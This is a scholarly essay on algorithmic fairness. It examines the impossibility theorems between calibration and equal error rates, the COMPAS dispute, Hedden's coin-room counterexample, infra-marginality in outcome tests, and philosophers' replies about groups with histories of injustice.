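Arrhenius draws a stronger conclusion from the population theorems than anyone quoted above does from the fairness theorems. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he writes that the population results seem to show that our considered beliefs are inconsistent. In a passage quoted in Moberger's *Impossible Ethics* (2024), he infers that "at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false." He adds that a moral theory arguably must be consistent to be justified, so we seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. Moberger notes that Arrhenius presents this as a threat to overcome and does not endorse it.

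The inference depends on how secure the beliefs were. If mathematicians discovered that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 contradict each other, we would begin to doubt all of arithmetic, because the two claims seem equally certain. Moberger argues that a contradiction is much less alarming when one of the beliefs is less compelling than the others and has a separate basis, since we may be able to reject it and keep the rest. Even equally compelling beliefs can be reliable when they conflict. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, we can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose, although these beliefs cannot all be true.

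The lottery comparison helps little when there are only two criteria, since one mistake would then be half of the total. Moberger's other point is more relevant. Arrhenius says the beliefs behind his conditions have survived as much scrutiny as anyone could ask for, and *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* describes such conditions as ones that everyone seems to accept. Equalized odds and predictive parity have never had that kind of support. Each side in the COMPAS dispute defended one against the other, so a proof that they conflict may only show that one side was wrong.

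Calibration and balance also differ from Arrhenius's conditions in that they can be met together in some circumstances. Ruth Barcan Marcus argues in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that moral principles are consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who has two patients in equal need and time to save only one. The doctor ought to save each of them, but his moral code is consistent because he could have obeyed it with more time. By this standard, calibration and balance are consistent too, since an algorithm can meet both where base rates are equal. No change of circumstances would make it possible to meet all of Arrhenius's conditions, because they concern a ranking of every possible population, which has to include all four worlds whether or not any of them ever exists.

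One objection to Marcus's standard is that it is too easy to meet. The rules "always tell the truth" and "never hurt anyone's feelings" together meet it because there could be a world in which the truth never hurts. Someone who has to live by both rules in the actual world may reasonably want more from a moral code. The objection is especially strong for fairness criteria, because people mainly want them for societies in which groups differ.

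Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, sets out how such a conflict can become a contradiction in the actual world. Suppose a court ought to use calibrated scores and also ought to use balanced scores. On the principle that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, the court ought to use scores that are both calibrated and balanced. But the court cannot do this when base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect, so on the principle that "ought" implies "can", it is not true that the court ought to do it. Anyone who accepts both duties and both principles therefore contradicts herself, even though the court could fulfil both duties if base rates were equal or prediction were perfect.

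This is the best reply to Marcus, but it works only against people who accept both added principles. Sayre-McCord finds the principles attractive but concedes that believers in genuine dilemmas can reasonably reject one or the other. They may say that the doctor ought to save each patient but deny that he ought to save both. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, treats having to give up very plausible principles of this kind as a reason against believing in genuine dilemmas.

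The contradiction also requires a duty to make predictions. If the criteria govern only how predictions are made, a court can satisfy both by making none. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, one of the authors in Raghavan's survey, argues for something close to this. He thinks punishment should depend on what people have done rather than what they are likely to do. For detention before trial, giving up prediction could mean releasing everyone. This would avoid the conflict between the two criteria, but it might create another between fairness to defendants and public safety.

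Sayre-McCord has a further argument that counts against treating both criteria as strict duties. He thinks it is unfair for a god, a legal system or morality to demand the impossible. He concludes that any moral theory that generates dilemmas has a "fairer counterpart", which is the same except that it replaces two incompatible duties with a duty to fulfil one or the other. For risk scores, the fairer counterpart would require a court to use either calibrated or balanced scores when it could not have both. One might object that a fairer morality need not be the true one, just as a fairer law need not be the law of the land. Sayre-McCord replies that morality differs from law here, because finding a morally better set of principles gives us a reason to think they are the real ones.

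A more modest version of the conflict reading survives this argument. Sayre-McCord himself accepts that someone who rightly breaks a promise may still owe an apology or compensation. Similarly, a court might be right to choose calibrated scores and still owe something to the defendants who would not have reoffended and who bore a higher risk of detention because of their group. On this view, someone has a legitimate complaint whichever criterion the court gives up, because each violation is unfair in one respect, but the court has done nothing wrong and nobody's values are inconsistent. The view assumes that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, which Hedden disputes.

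### Different beliefs about the data

In *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, Friedler and co-authors offer a rival explanation of why the criteria clash. They argue that each criterion depends on assumptions about the world that its supporters rarely state. Someone who accepts the training data as given assumes that the data contain no structural bias and that reproducing them would be just. People with other assumptions will want other criteria, and Friedler and co-authors regard the mathematical incompatibility as "a formal statement of this more philosophical difference."

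Suppose that 40 out of every 100 defendants in each of two groups commit another crime, but the police arrest 36 of those 40 in one group and 24 in the other. A score calibrated to arrests will average 0.36 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A person who believes policing works like this has good reason to reject calibration to arrests. Another person may believe that arrests reflect crime accurately and trust calibrated scores as measures of risk. These two people could share all their values and still prefer different criteria. If the first person is right, the criteria also don't conflict when applied to actual offending, because its base rates are equal. Raghavan reports a related finding by Blum and Stangl, who show that requiring equal error rates can make decisions more accurate under certain assumptions about how bias enters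 the data.

This explanation has limits. If 40 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other really do reoffend, and the police arrest all of them, the theorems apply to actual offending, and no belief about the records will remove the conflict. People who agree on these figures may still disagree about whether it is just to base decisions on a difference that past injustice helped to cause. That disagreement is about values, as the article's subtitle, "Different Value Systems Require Different Mechanisms For Fair Decision Making", suggests, but it is mainly between people. On this account, someone with a settled view of the data and of what justice requires would have no reason to want incompatible criteria.

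### How researchers have responded

The responses in Raghavan's survey vary widely. Specialists in actuarial risk assessment mostly prioritize calibration. Two of them, Skeem and Lowenkamp, argue that other measures of fairness depend on it, because comparing a tool's accuracy across groups makes little sense if the tool is badly calibrated. The philosophers Loi and Heitz hold that fairness requires calibration only if its absence would leave one group worse off than another.

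Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error rates because they depend on people far from the decision threshold, a problem called *infra-marginality*. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50 percent, including 10 of the 60 people in one group who would not reoffend. If 100 people with a 90 percent risk join that group, the court will detain all of them, including about 10 who would not reoffend. The group's false positive rate will rise from 17 percent (10 of 60) to 29 percent (20 of 70), although the court has not changed its threshold or its treatment of anyone else.

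Other researchers want to change the decision rather than the algorithm. Ben Green argues for identifying the inequalities that matter and the reforms that might reduce them before asking whether an algorithm could help. Jenny Davis and colleagues propose "algorithmic reparation", under which a hiring tool would deliberately give higher scores to women and other applicants whom past hiring excluded. Neither proposal requires meeting the standard criteria for their own sake, so neither has to resolve the conflict between them.

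Raghavan finds no consensus among these positions. He also writes that society does not agree on what fairness is, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that there are reasonable conditions "on which we broadly agree". Most of the researchers he surveys give priority to one criterion or set the criteria aside. This looks more like a disagreement between people than a conflict within any one of them.

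One proposal in the survey does help explain why unequal error rates seem unfair. Mayson suggests treating a high risk score as a sign that someone needs support, and Barabas and colleagues would use data to find out which kinds of support reduce risk. Raghavan points out that the theorems would still apply to predictions of need, but he thinks we may mind this less when the decision is meant to help people. If a flag in North County led to an offer of housing instead of jail, defendants who would not reoffend would still be wrongly flagged more often there than in South, but few of them would complain. If housing were scarce, the people the tool wrongly passed over would be the ones to complain. The false positive rate seems to matter to defendants because it tracks who suffers from mistakes, and how much it matters depends on what a mistake does to them.

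## Hedden's coin case against the criteria

Hedden argues that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, and that the same is true of violations of almost every other statistical criterion. His argument depends on one example about coins.

In a blog post for general readers, Hedden describes two ways to test whether a criterion is necessary for fairness. One is to examine whether the moral idea behind the criterion holds up. The other is to find a clearly fair algorithm and check whether it violates the criterion. One violation shows that the criterion isn't necessary, however unusual the algorithm, just as the platypus disproves the claim that all mammals bear live young. If the algorithm satisfies the criterion, the criterion might still be unnecessary, because another fair algorithm could violate it.

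It is hard to find an algorithm that everyone agrees is fair. When an algorithm predicts crime or success at work, people disagree about which facts it should use and which of those facts stand in for race or sex, disputes that Hedden's coin case avoids.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* also limits its subject to unfairness to individuals *in virtue of their group membership*, which requires, roughly, that membership cause or explain how the algorithm treats them. An employer who rejects a candidate for poor eye contact may be unfair to her, but not in this sense if eye contact is unrelated to her sex or race. Hedden sets aside unfairness to groups as such. An employer who treats one woman worse because of her sex, but does other things that benefit women overall, is unfair to her but perhaps not to women as a group.

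Hedden is mainly concerned with predictions, not with the decisions people base on them. The same prediction can serve a good purpose or a bad one, or just satisfy curiosity, and he thinks a fair prediction remains fair when someone misuses it.

### Two rooms of coins

Forty people each receive a coin at random, and a second random draw sends twenty of them to room A and twenty to room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Hedden's algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads, using the number on the label as the person's risk score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.

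In room A, 12 people have coins with a bias of 0.75 and 8 have coins with a bias of 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins with a bias of 0.6 and 10 have coins with a bias of 0.4. Suppose the share of coins that land heads in each group exactly equals the bias on their labels. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads, as does 1 of the 8 labelled 0.125. In room B, 6 of the coins labelled 0.6 and 4 of those labelled 0.4 land heads.

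| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| **Calibration within groups:** share of heads at each score | 9/12 at 0.75, 1/8 at 0.125 | 6/10 at 0.6, 4/10 at 0.4 |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
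| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The table rows below the base rate cover the eleven criteria, one per row. Ten of them require the row's figure to be the same in both rooms, and the algorithm violates all ten. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because in both rooms the share of coins with a given score that land heads equals that score.

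Real coin flips would rarely match the labels so exactly. All ten coins labelled 0.6 could land tails, and then even calibration would fail through bad luck. Hedden therefore states every criterion in terms of what we should expect to happen rather than what does happen. Calibration then cannot fail in the coin case, because we should expect 60 percent of people with a coin labelled 0.6 to get heads, whichever room they are in.

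Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair. It uses only the label, which is the right thing to use and has no connection with the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. In the blog post, Hedden calls the judgement that the algorithm is fair "bedrock", meaning that he does not derive it from a theory of fairness. This is open to a complaint made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that writers on algorithmic fairness often assume something is manifestly fair without explaining what they mean by fairness. But a counterexample needs only the judgement, and it is hard to see what anyone in either room could object to.

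Hedden gives three answers to the objection that the algorithm is fair only because nothing depends on its predictions. First, anyone who makes this objection accepts that the algorithm is fair, and if unfairness appears only when someone acts on a prediction, it is more natural to blame the action. Second, a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, as when a person disbelieves a witness because of her race. Third, suppose the predictions did have consequences, and everyone with a prediction of heads had to pay ten dollars. Of the people whose coins land tails, 40 percent in room B would pay because of a mistake, compared with 30 percent in room A, but Hedden would still see no unfairness to anyone on the basis of their room.

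### Why the equal base rates matter

In the coin case, half the people in each room are heads people, so the violations cannot come from unequal base rates, which people often blame for the conflict between the criteria. Equalizing base rates would therefore not make a fair algorithm satisfy the criteria.

Because the base rates are equal, pessimists also cannot reply that every useful algorithm was bound to violate some criterion and that Hedden's was merely the least unfair one available. In the coin case, an algorithm can satisfy all eleven criteria by ignoring the labels, giving everyone a score of 0.5, and predicting heads for half the people in each room, chosen by lot. In expectation, every figure in the table is then the same for both rooms. But this lottery makes about 10 mistakes in each room, whereas Hedden's algorithm makes 4 in room A and 8 in room B. Anyone who thinks the ten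 criteria are necessary for fairness has to call the lottery fairer, although it predicts worse for both rooms and treats people with very different coins alike.

### Infra-marginality

The violations occur because both rooms have the same cutoff of 0.5, but Room B's coins are closer to it than Room A's. Room B's coins are all within 0.1 of the cutoff, so they are hard to predict, and the algorithm is wrong about 40 percent of them, compared with only 20 percent in Room A. This is the same infra-marginality that makes error rates depend on people far from the cutoff, and it affects many of the other criteria too.

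The problem was first studied in detail in research on police searches. A common test for racial bias compares how often searches of different groups find contraband. If searches of minority drivers succeed less often, the police seem to be searching them on weaker evidence. Ayres (2002) pointed out in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* that this test may measure only the average search. Bias depends on the weakest evidence that will lead an officer to search someone, and a lower average success rate does not prove that this minimum is lower for minority drivers.

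Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give an example in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose that some white drivers have a 1 percent chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75 percent chance, while some Black drivers have a 1 percent chance and the rest have a 50 percent chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. They then find contraband in 75 percent of searches of white drivers and 50 percent of searches of Black drivers, although they apply the same standard to both.

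The statistics can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. In another of their examples, police discriminate against "blue" drivers by searching them if they are at least 25 percent likely to have contraband, but searching "red" drivers only if they are at least 30 percent likely to. Yet the police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and they find contraband in 39 percent of the red searches and 44 percent of the blue ones. Both comparisons suggest discrimination against red drivers. They mislead because blue drivers' risks are more spread out, which makes it easier to tell the guilty from the innocent.

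The success rate of searches is their positive predictive value, so infra-marginality is as much a problem for predictive parity, which Northpointe defended, as for the error rates that ProPublica compared.

Corbett-Davies and Goel brought the problem into the debate about algorithms. They argue that fairness usually requires a single cutoff, set by weighing the costs of detention against its benefits. Suppose detaining someone costs *c* and preventing a violent crime is worth *b*. Detaining a person with risk *r* has an average benefit of *rb*, so it is worthwhile if *r* is above *c*/*b*. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cutoff is 25 percent. When the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, this calculation gives no reason to use different cutoffs for different races.

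In the Broward County data, the police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for a violent offence, and a single detention cutoff of 25 percent risk gives Black defendants a higher false positive rate. The least harmful way to equalize the rates is to raise the cutoff to 31 percent for Black defendants and lower it to 17 percent for white defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper assigns these two figures to the wrong groups. Its version would widen the gap, and it later describes white defendants as facing the overly strict cutoff.) A court that followed this rule would detain a white defendant with a 20 percent risk and release a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel think both groups could be worse off, because Black communities would suffer more violent crime if most victims came from the defendants' own communities.

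Corbett-Davies and Goel also question the claim that a duty to equalize error rates encourages institutions to collect better data, since an institution can meet that duty by discarding information. In their model, the predictions were already slightly better for Black defendants than for white defendants. Given one defendant who was rearrested and one who was not, the model ranked the rearrested defendant as riskier 76 percent of the time when both were Black and 75 percent of the time when both were white. They then made the Black defendants' scores less accurate by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. Since the average Black defendant was below the 25 percent cutoff, this moved people out of detention. The false positive rates became equal when the model ranked Black defendants correctly only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

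These results show that a gap in error rates is weak evidence of a double standard, but not that the gap is fair. Someone could accept that a court used one cutoff for everybody and still object that harmless people in one group were more likely to go to jail. The coin case addresses that objection more directly, since the rooms have unequal error rates and nobody seems to have a complaint.

### From coins to people

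Hedden argues that the example does not depend on coins. An algorithm that predicts reoffending could be perfectly calibrated for every individual, so that a person with a score of 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of reoffending. If the defendants are randomly assigned to two rooms and most of the clear cases happen to end up in one, the algorithm can violate the same ten criteria. The defendants' features may result from injustice, such as poor schools or heavy policing, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of the room they are in.

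The coin case only has to be possible to serve as a counterexample, so its improbability doesn't weaken the argument. With rooms of twenty, a random draw would produce the exact division in the case only about once in 138 billion tries, but less extreme divisions also violate the criteria.

Hedden accepts that the rooms differ from races and sexes, which have histories of oppression and affect both what people do and what information an algorithm has about them. Critics think this difference is decisive. One objection, which Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*, is that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

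Hedden also rejects a weaker view of the criteria, on which a violation always makes an algorithm unfair in one respect, even if the algorithm is fair overall. On this view, the coin algorithm would have ten small faults that its accuracy outweighed. Hedden replies in a footnote that the algorithm is *perfectly* fair, so the violations do not make it unfair in any respect. This is a stronger judgement than he needs to show that the criteria are not necessary for fairness, and a reader could accept that the algorithm is fair without being sure that it is perfectly fair. But a defender of the weaker view would have to explain what is unfair about room B's higher error rates, when the only cause is that its people happened to receive coins that are harder to predict.

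### Long's argument about false positive rates

Long argues separately that unequal false positive rates are not unfair. His argument concerns decisions as well as predictions, and it doesn't rely on coins or random groups.

A course has two discussion sections of 30 students each, and every final paper deserves either an A or a B. Twenty papers in Section 1 deserve an A, compared with 10 in Section 2. The grader gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80 percent of the Bs are correct in each section. So of the students who deserve an A, 2 out of 20 in Section 1 get a B (10 percent), compared with 4 out of 10 in Section 2 (40 percent). Filbert, one of those four, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because he was in Section 2.

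Long thinks that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about the section, because he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. If a higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer being in another group, it gives them no complaint about the procedure, and if no member has a complaint, the procedure is not unfair to them. Long adds a variation in which the grader is harsher on Section 1, giving it 12 Bs, of which only 75 percent are correct. The false positive rate is still higher in Section 2 (40 percent, compared with 15 percent in Section 1), but now Filbert should be glad to be in Section 2.

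Long doesn't show that Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1. He says that Filbert's risk of a mistake would be 20 percent in either section, but that is the chance that a B the grader has given is wrong. Filbert is complaining about the chance that a student who deserves an A will get a B. The equally reliable Bs also don't prove that the grader treated the sections alike. On Long's figures, an A is correct 90 percent of the time in Section 1 and 60 percent in Section 2. A grader who marked Section 2 down because she expected its students to be weak could produce the same numbers, and then Filbert would have good reason to prefer Section 1.

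The argument works better if we hold Filbert's paper fixed. If the grader looks only at the paper, Filbert would have received a B in Section 1 too. Section 2 has a higher false positive rate because more of its A papers look like B papers, just as more of the coins in room B are close to the cutoff.

The same point applies to the hypothetical counties of North and South. The tool is more likely to flag a random non-reoffender in North than in South. But if it looks only at a defendant's record, a defendant with the same record would get the same rating in either county. Race is a harder case, because a person's race can affect what is in the record.

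Long's second argument is that equalizing false positive rates would have implausible results. The grader would have to raise some grades in Section 2 or lower some in Section 1, and Long sees no fairness-based reason to do either. He also imagines a programme that gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk received money. A defender could avoid this result by applying the criterion only to predictions that harm people. But an undeserved B also harms a student, so the criterion would still apply to the grades.

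Long also explains why the criterion is attractive. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, but only 120 people can go. A fair lottery gives everyone the same 20 percent chance of missing out, so it excludes the same share of qualified men and qualified women. Equal false positive rates seem to be the same kind of equality. But the lottery's organizers know who is qualified, whereas a court does not know which defendants would stay out of trouble, so it cannot hold a lottery among them. It can only apply a standard to the evidence it has, and equalizing the rates usually means applying different standards to different groups.

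The abstract of Long's published article calls equal false positive rates "morally irrelevant", but Long thinks the rates can matter indirectly. Detaining harmless people may do more damage to a community as the share of them detained rises, which would justify a higher cutoff there. Unequal rates can also indicate a badly calibrated tool. Hedden similarly accepts that violating one of the ten criteria may be evidence that an algorithm relies on group membership or a proxy for it. An auditor who finds a large gap in error rates therefore still has a reason to investigate.

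### What follows for the theorems

If Hedden is right, fairness does not require balance, so the incompatibility of calibration and balance when base rates differ does not show that requirements of fairness conflict. The theorem about predictive parity and equalized odds matters even less morally, since the coin algorithm violates both. The argument therefore does not support Northpointe's defence that COMPAS had similar predictive values for both races, but it is compatible with the defence by Flores and colleagues, who compared rearrest rates at each rating.

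The coins also show that a fair algorithm is possible when base rates differ. If the draw had put more high-bias coins in room A, more people there would have flipped heads, and reading the labels would have been just as fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly say that the theorems mainly identify "incompatibilities between various problematic fairness criteria" rather than fundamental limits on fair machine learning.

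On this reading, someone who believed that fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates was mistaken about fairness. She may still regret that more harmless people go to jail in one group than in another, and want to change the laws or social conditions that produce the difference. But the theorems would not show that she has to give up one kind of fairness to get another.

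## Whether the coin case carries over to race and sex

The coin case refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but fairness might still require them for some kinds of prediction. Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi illustrate this with an analogy in *People are not coins* (2022). A healthy red whale would refute the claim that a whale is healthy only if it is blue. But if there are two kinds of whale and the red one belongs to the first, whales of the second kind might still have to be blue to be healthy. They think that most predictions about people are like the second kind of whale, and that the coin case doesn't show whether fairness requires equal error rates for them.

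### Judging one person by the record of others

We can find out how likely a coin is to land heads by tossing it a thousand times, or by tossing a thousand identical coins once each. With people, we can usually use only the second method. A 50-year-old cannot live through the next ten years a thousand times, so researchers who want to know her chance of dying of cancer in that period follow a thousand people of her age and count the deaths. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, but COMPAS similarly relies on data about thousands of other defendants. In *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch considers this reliance inherent in scoring models, which estimate a person's behaviour from the statistics of their demographic groups.

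Viganò and colleagues think the difference matters morally. Suppose one insurer sets a driver's premium from her own accident record, and another sets it from the accidents of people who share her age and sex. The second insurer makes her pay for what strangers did. This seems to violate the principle, defended by several philosophers, that we should treat people as individuals. But other reasons can outweigh it. A doctor in an emergency room, for example, should use statistics about a patient's race if they improve the chance of saving the patient's life.

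To get from this principle to a statistical criterion, they imagine a prediction that uses other people's data and raises the chance of preventing a serious wrong from 60 to 80 percent. The benefit might justify the prediction, but perhaps only if its mistakes harm different groups proportionately, and satisfying equalized odds might make the harm proportionate. They accept that the coin case refutes the ten criteria as requirements on every prediction. But they argue that the coin case gives no reason to exclude any of the criteria for predictions from other people's data, though they don't claim to know which one holds there.

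They do not discuss Hedden's extension of the coin case to defendants. The extension also covers algorithms that learned from data about other people, provided the algorithms get each person's probability right. A defendant assigned by lottery to the room with more hard cases can object that the court judged him by what strangers did, but he could make the same objection in the other room. So predictions of this kind can also be fair without equal error rates between groups.

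One might reply that an algorithm trained on other people rarely gets each person's probability right. It may give a score of 0.3 both to people with a 10 percent risk and to people with a 50 percent risk. Those with a 10 percent risk can then complain that their score is inaccurate, but they still can't complain about their room, because it was assigned by lottery.

The two kinds of prediction are also less distinct than they look. Frederick Schauer argues that individual evidence depends on generalizations too. Viganò and colleagues answer that we can generalize from one person's own past, just as we can toss one coin repeatedly. But they count having a stable job and dependent children among the facts that require no comparison with other people. It is hard to see how a lender could learn anything about a first-time borrower from the fact that they have children without knowing how other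 parents had repaid their loans.

Even if the principle is sound, equalized odds does not satisfy it, because a court that equalizes its error rates still judges every defendant by what other people did. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, thinks the right to be treated as an individual counts against predictive punishment itself, so reforms aimed at fairness do not go far enough. Viganò and colleagues can explain why mistakes should fall equally on *groups* only if they have a reason why the groups matter, and that reason has to come from how races and sexes differ from rooms.

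### Groups with a history

Nobody has suffered for generations because they were in room B. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* makes a similar point about left-handedness. If one employer rejected left-handed applicants, we might merely find it irrational, but we would care much more if left-handed people lost opportunities everywhere.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, build this difference into a principle. A predictive model is just, they argue, only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. One reason they give is that sensors, censuses and medical research have tended to work better for people who are already better off, and giving priority to disadvantaged groups helps to remedy this. They also think that a model's makers should avoid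 helping to sustain the injustice.

They think a violation is worse if its cause is objectionable, if the model's makers could easily have avoided it, or if a powerful organisation endorses the model. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that performs worse for people with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the norm for cameras.

The principle does not require equal performance. Suppose a model is right about 90 percent of an advantaged group and 70 percent of a disadvantaged one. If more data would raise the lower figure to 80 and reduce the higher one to 89, the model is unjust. Lowering the higher figure to 70 would not make it just, since better data would still be available. But if the only way to gain two points for the disadvantaged group was to lose thirty for the other, the model might be just despite the gap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation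 of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even models with the best possible performance for every subgroup generally perform unequally, because the groups' data differ.

People can also disagree about what counts as a disproportionate cost. Lazar and Stone compare one group's gains with another's losses, but the only cost of better data might be money spent by the vendor. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that marginalized groups currently bear the costs of poor classification. It proposes using legal liability to shift those costs to the companies that provide the models, or sometimes to the people who make the decisions.

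Lazar and Stone agree with Hedden that the coin algorithm involves no injustice. Its errors have an innocent statistical explanation, the rooms have no background of injustice, and nothing is at stake. But they think examples this abstract often remove the features that create injustice, and that we cannot assume our verdict will hold once we restore those features. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that injustice can give us reasons to care about unequal performance, and that these reasons depend on the context "rather than being applicable in every logically possible world."

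A small change to the coin case shows what their principle adds. Room A stays as it was, but every coin in room B now has either two heads or two tails. Nobody has cleaned the labels in years, so the algorithm can tell only which of two piles a coin came from. Six of the ten coins in the first pile are two-headed, as are four of the ten in the second, so the algorithm gives each coin in the first pile a score of 0.6 and each coin in the second a score of 0.4. Every figure for the eleven criteria is then the same as in Hedden's version. But now someone could prevent all eight mistakes in room B just by wiping the labels. If nobody does so because the people in room B have low standing, those people have a serious complaint.

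Since the two versions have identical statistics, no statistical criterion can distinguish the fair one from the unfair one. Hedden could accept this, because the algorithm with the dirty labels is no longer the best available and he never claimed that calibration was enough for fairness. Lazar and Stone's principle would therefore add a requirement about avoidable errors, but it would not restore equalized odds as a requirement.

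Unavoidable errors are harder to judge. Lazar and Stone give infra-marginality as an example of an innocent cause of poor performance, but it may not be innocent when the groups are races, because poverty or heavy policing could put more of a group's members near the cutoff. Hedden would then say that society is unfair and the algorithm is not. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes testing whether the evidence would still be informative in similar worlds without the injustice. It concludes that a predictive policing algorithm fails this test and a camera-based system passes, which makes it more problematic to punish people on the basis of the algorithm. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that we cannot tell which cases are alike without considering structural injustice, and they want human decision-makers to deliberate about it. Both proposals depend on how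 a group came to have its features, which error rates do not reveal.

The COMPAS dispute did not produce the information needed to apply Lazar and Stone's principle. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was wrong about 36 percent of Black defendants and 33 percent of white defendants, but it missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. It therefore performed worse for Black defendants on some measures and not on others. To judge whether any worse performance was unjust, we would also need to know whether anyone could have built a better tool at a reasonable cost.

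### What social categories consist of

Hedden's algorithm seems fair partly because the number on a person's coin is unrelated to the room that person is in. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that sex and race cannot be separated in this way from the features that algorithms use.

They criticize a common method of looking for discrimination. In a well-known 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, the university had accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to the competitive ones. A standard analysis treats sex as a cause of department choice, and both as causes of admission. It then counts only the direct effect of sex as discrimination. This assumes that sex is a trait separate from department choice, and that it would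 mean the same thing even if men and women chose the same departments.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to treating "Catholic" as a trait that causes people to believe in papal infallibility. If the doctrine is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, we cannot remove it and still study the effects of the same religion. They think the social meaning of sex works similarly. More men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate mathematics with men. This makes mathematics "a male-y thing", and that is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society.

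A trait without such a meaning raises no special concern. Someone might reject applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would have nothing to do with those applicants' standing in society. If society started steering people with attached earlobes into the humanities, rejecting them would become a different kind of wrong. The rooms in Hedden's example, like earlobes today, have no such meaning.

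The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to an algorithm that predicts who will succeed as a programmer. The algorithm has no data on sex but learns to favour people who studied mathematics. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, it may be using sex anyway. Hedden's definition of unfairness can cover some such cases, because he counts treatment as being in virtue of group membership even if membership only explains another trait, which then explains the treatment. If a man's race led to more arrests and the arrests led to a high score, he was treated in virtue of his race in this sense, but nobody in the coin case is treated in virtue of their group membership.

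But the description does not settle whether the high score is unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that acting on sex is not always wrongful, and that we need a moral theory to determine when it is. Their argument also does not favor equalized odds over calibration, because both criteria sort people by a recorded label for race or sex. According to the encyclopedia, the strongest form of the argument implies that we can learn nothing about fairness between real social groups from comparisons of this kind. Anyone who accepts that must give up calibration too, and the theorems would then describe a conflict between measures that are irrelevant to fairness. Weinberger thinks the causal method can survive the argument if we focus on the signals of race and sex.

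### Predictions and the decisions they serve

Some scholars object to judging a prediction separately from its use, because the same mistake can harm a person in one setting and help him in another. For example, a mistakenly high risk score could lead to jail or to the kind of support that Mayson (2019) proposes for people with high scores. If a higher-risk rating in Broward leads to jail, Black defendants have the stronger complaint, because they have the higher false positive rate.

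Now suppose the county uses the same ratings to offer job training. The reoffenders whom the tool rated low then have a complaint, and they make up a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. The predictions are the same, but now white defendants are worse off. The same type of error can also harm one group more than another. For example, when a court sets bail too high, it does more harm to defendants who have little money.

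Hedden's first reply is that any unfairness belongs to the decision and not to the prediction. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the criteria apply to predictions, but it does not address the view that they apply to decisions, and ProPublica's complaint was largely about what happened to defendants.

Hedden's second reply is that a belief alone can wrong someone. To support it, he alludes to a dinner that the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman at Franklin's club handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Hedden suggests that there is something objectionable about merely believing, on the basis of statistics, that a Black man is on the staff. But the example also supports critics who emphasize history. If the woman had mistaken a guest for staff because most people in his part of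 the room were staff, the error would have been embarrassing but much less insulting.

Hedden's third reply is that the coin case would stay fair with payoffs, but Lazar and Stone are less sure. They think it starts to seem unfair if people play repeatedly under the same conditions, with benefits and burdens attached. If people pay ten dollars each time their coin is predicted to land heads, and the same people play a hundred rounds with the same coins, room B will pay about $4,000 for mistaken predictions and room A about $3,000. But room A will pay $12,000 in total and room B $10,000. Which room has the worse deal therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to charge people for correct predictions.

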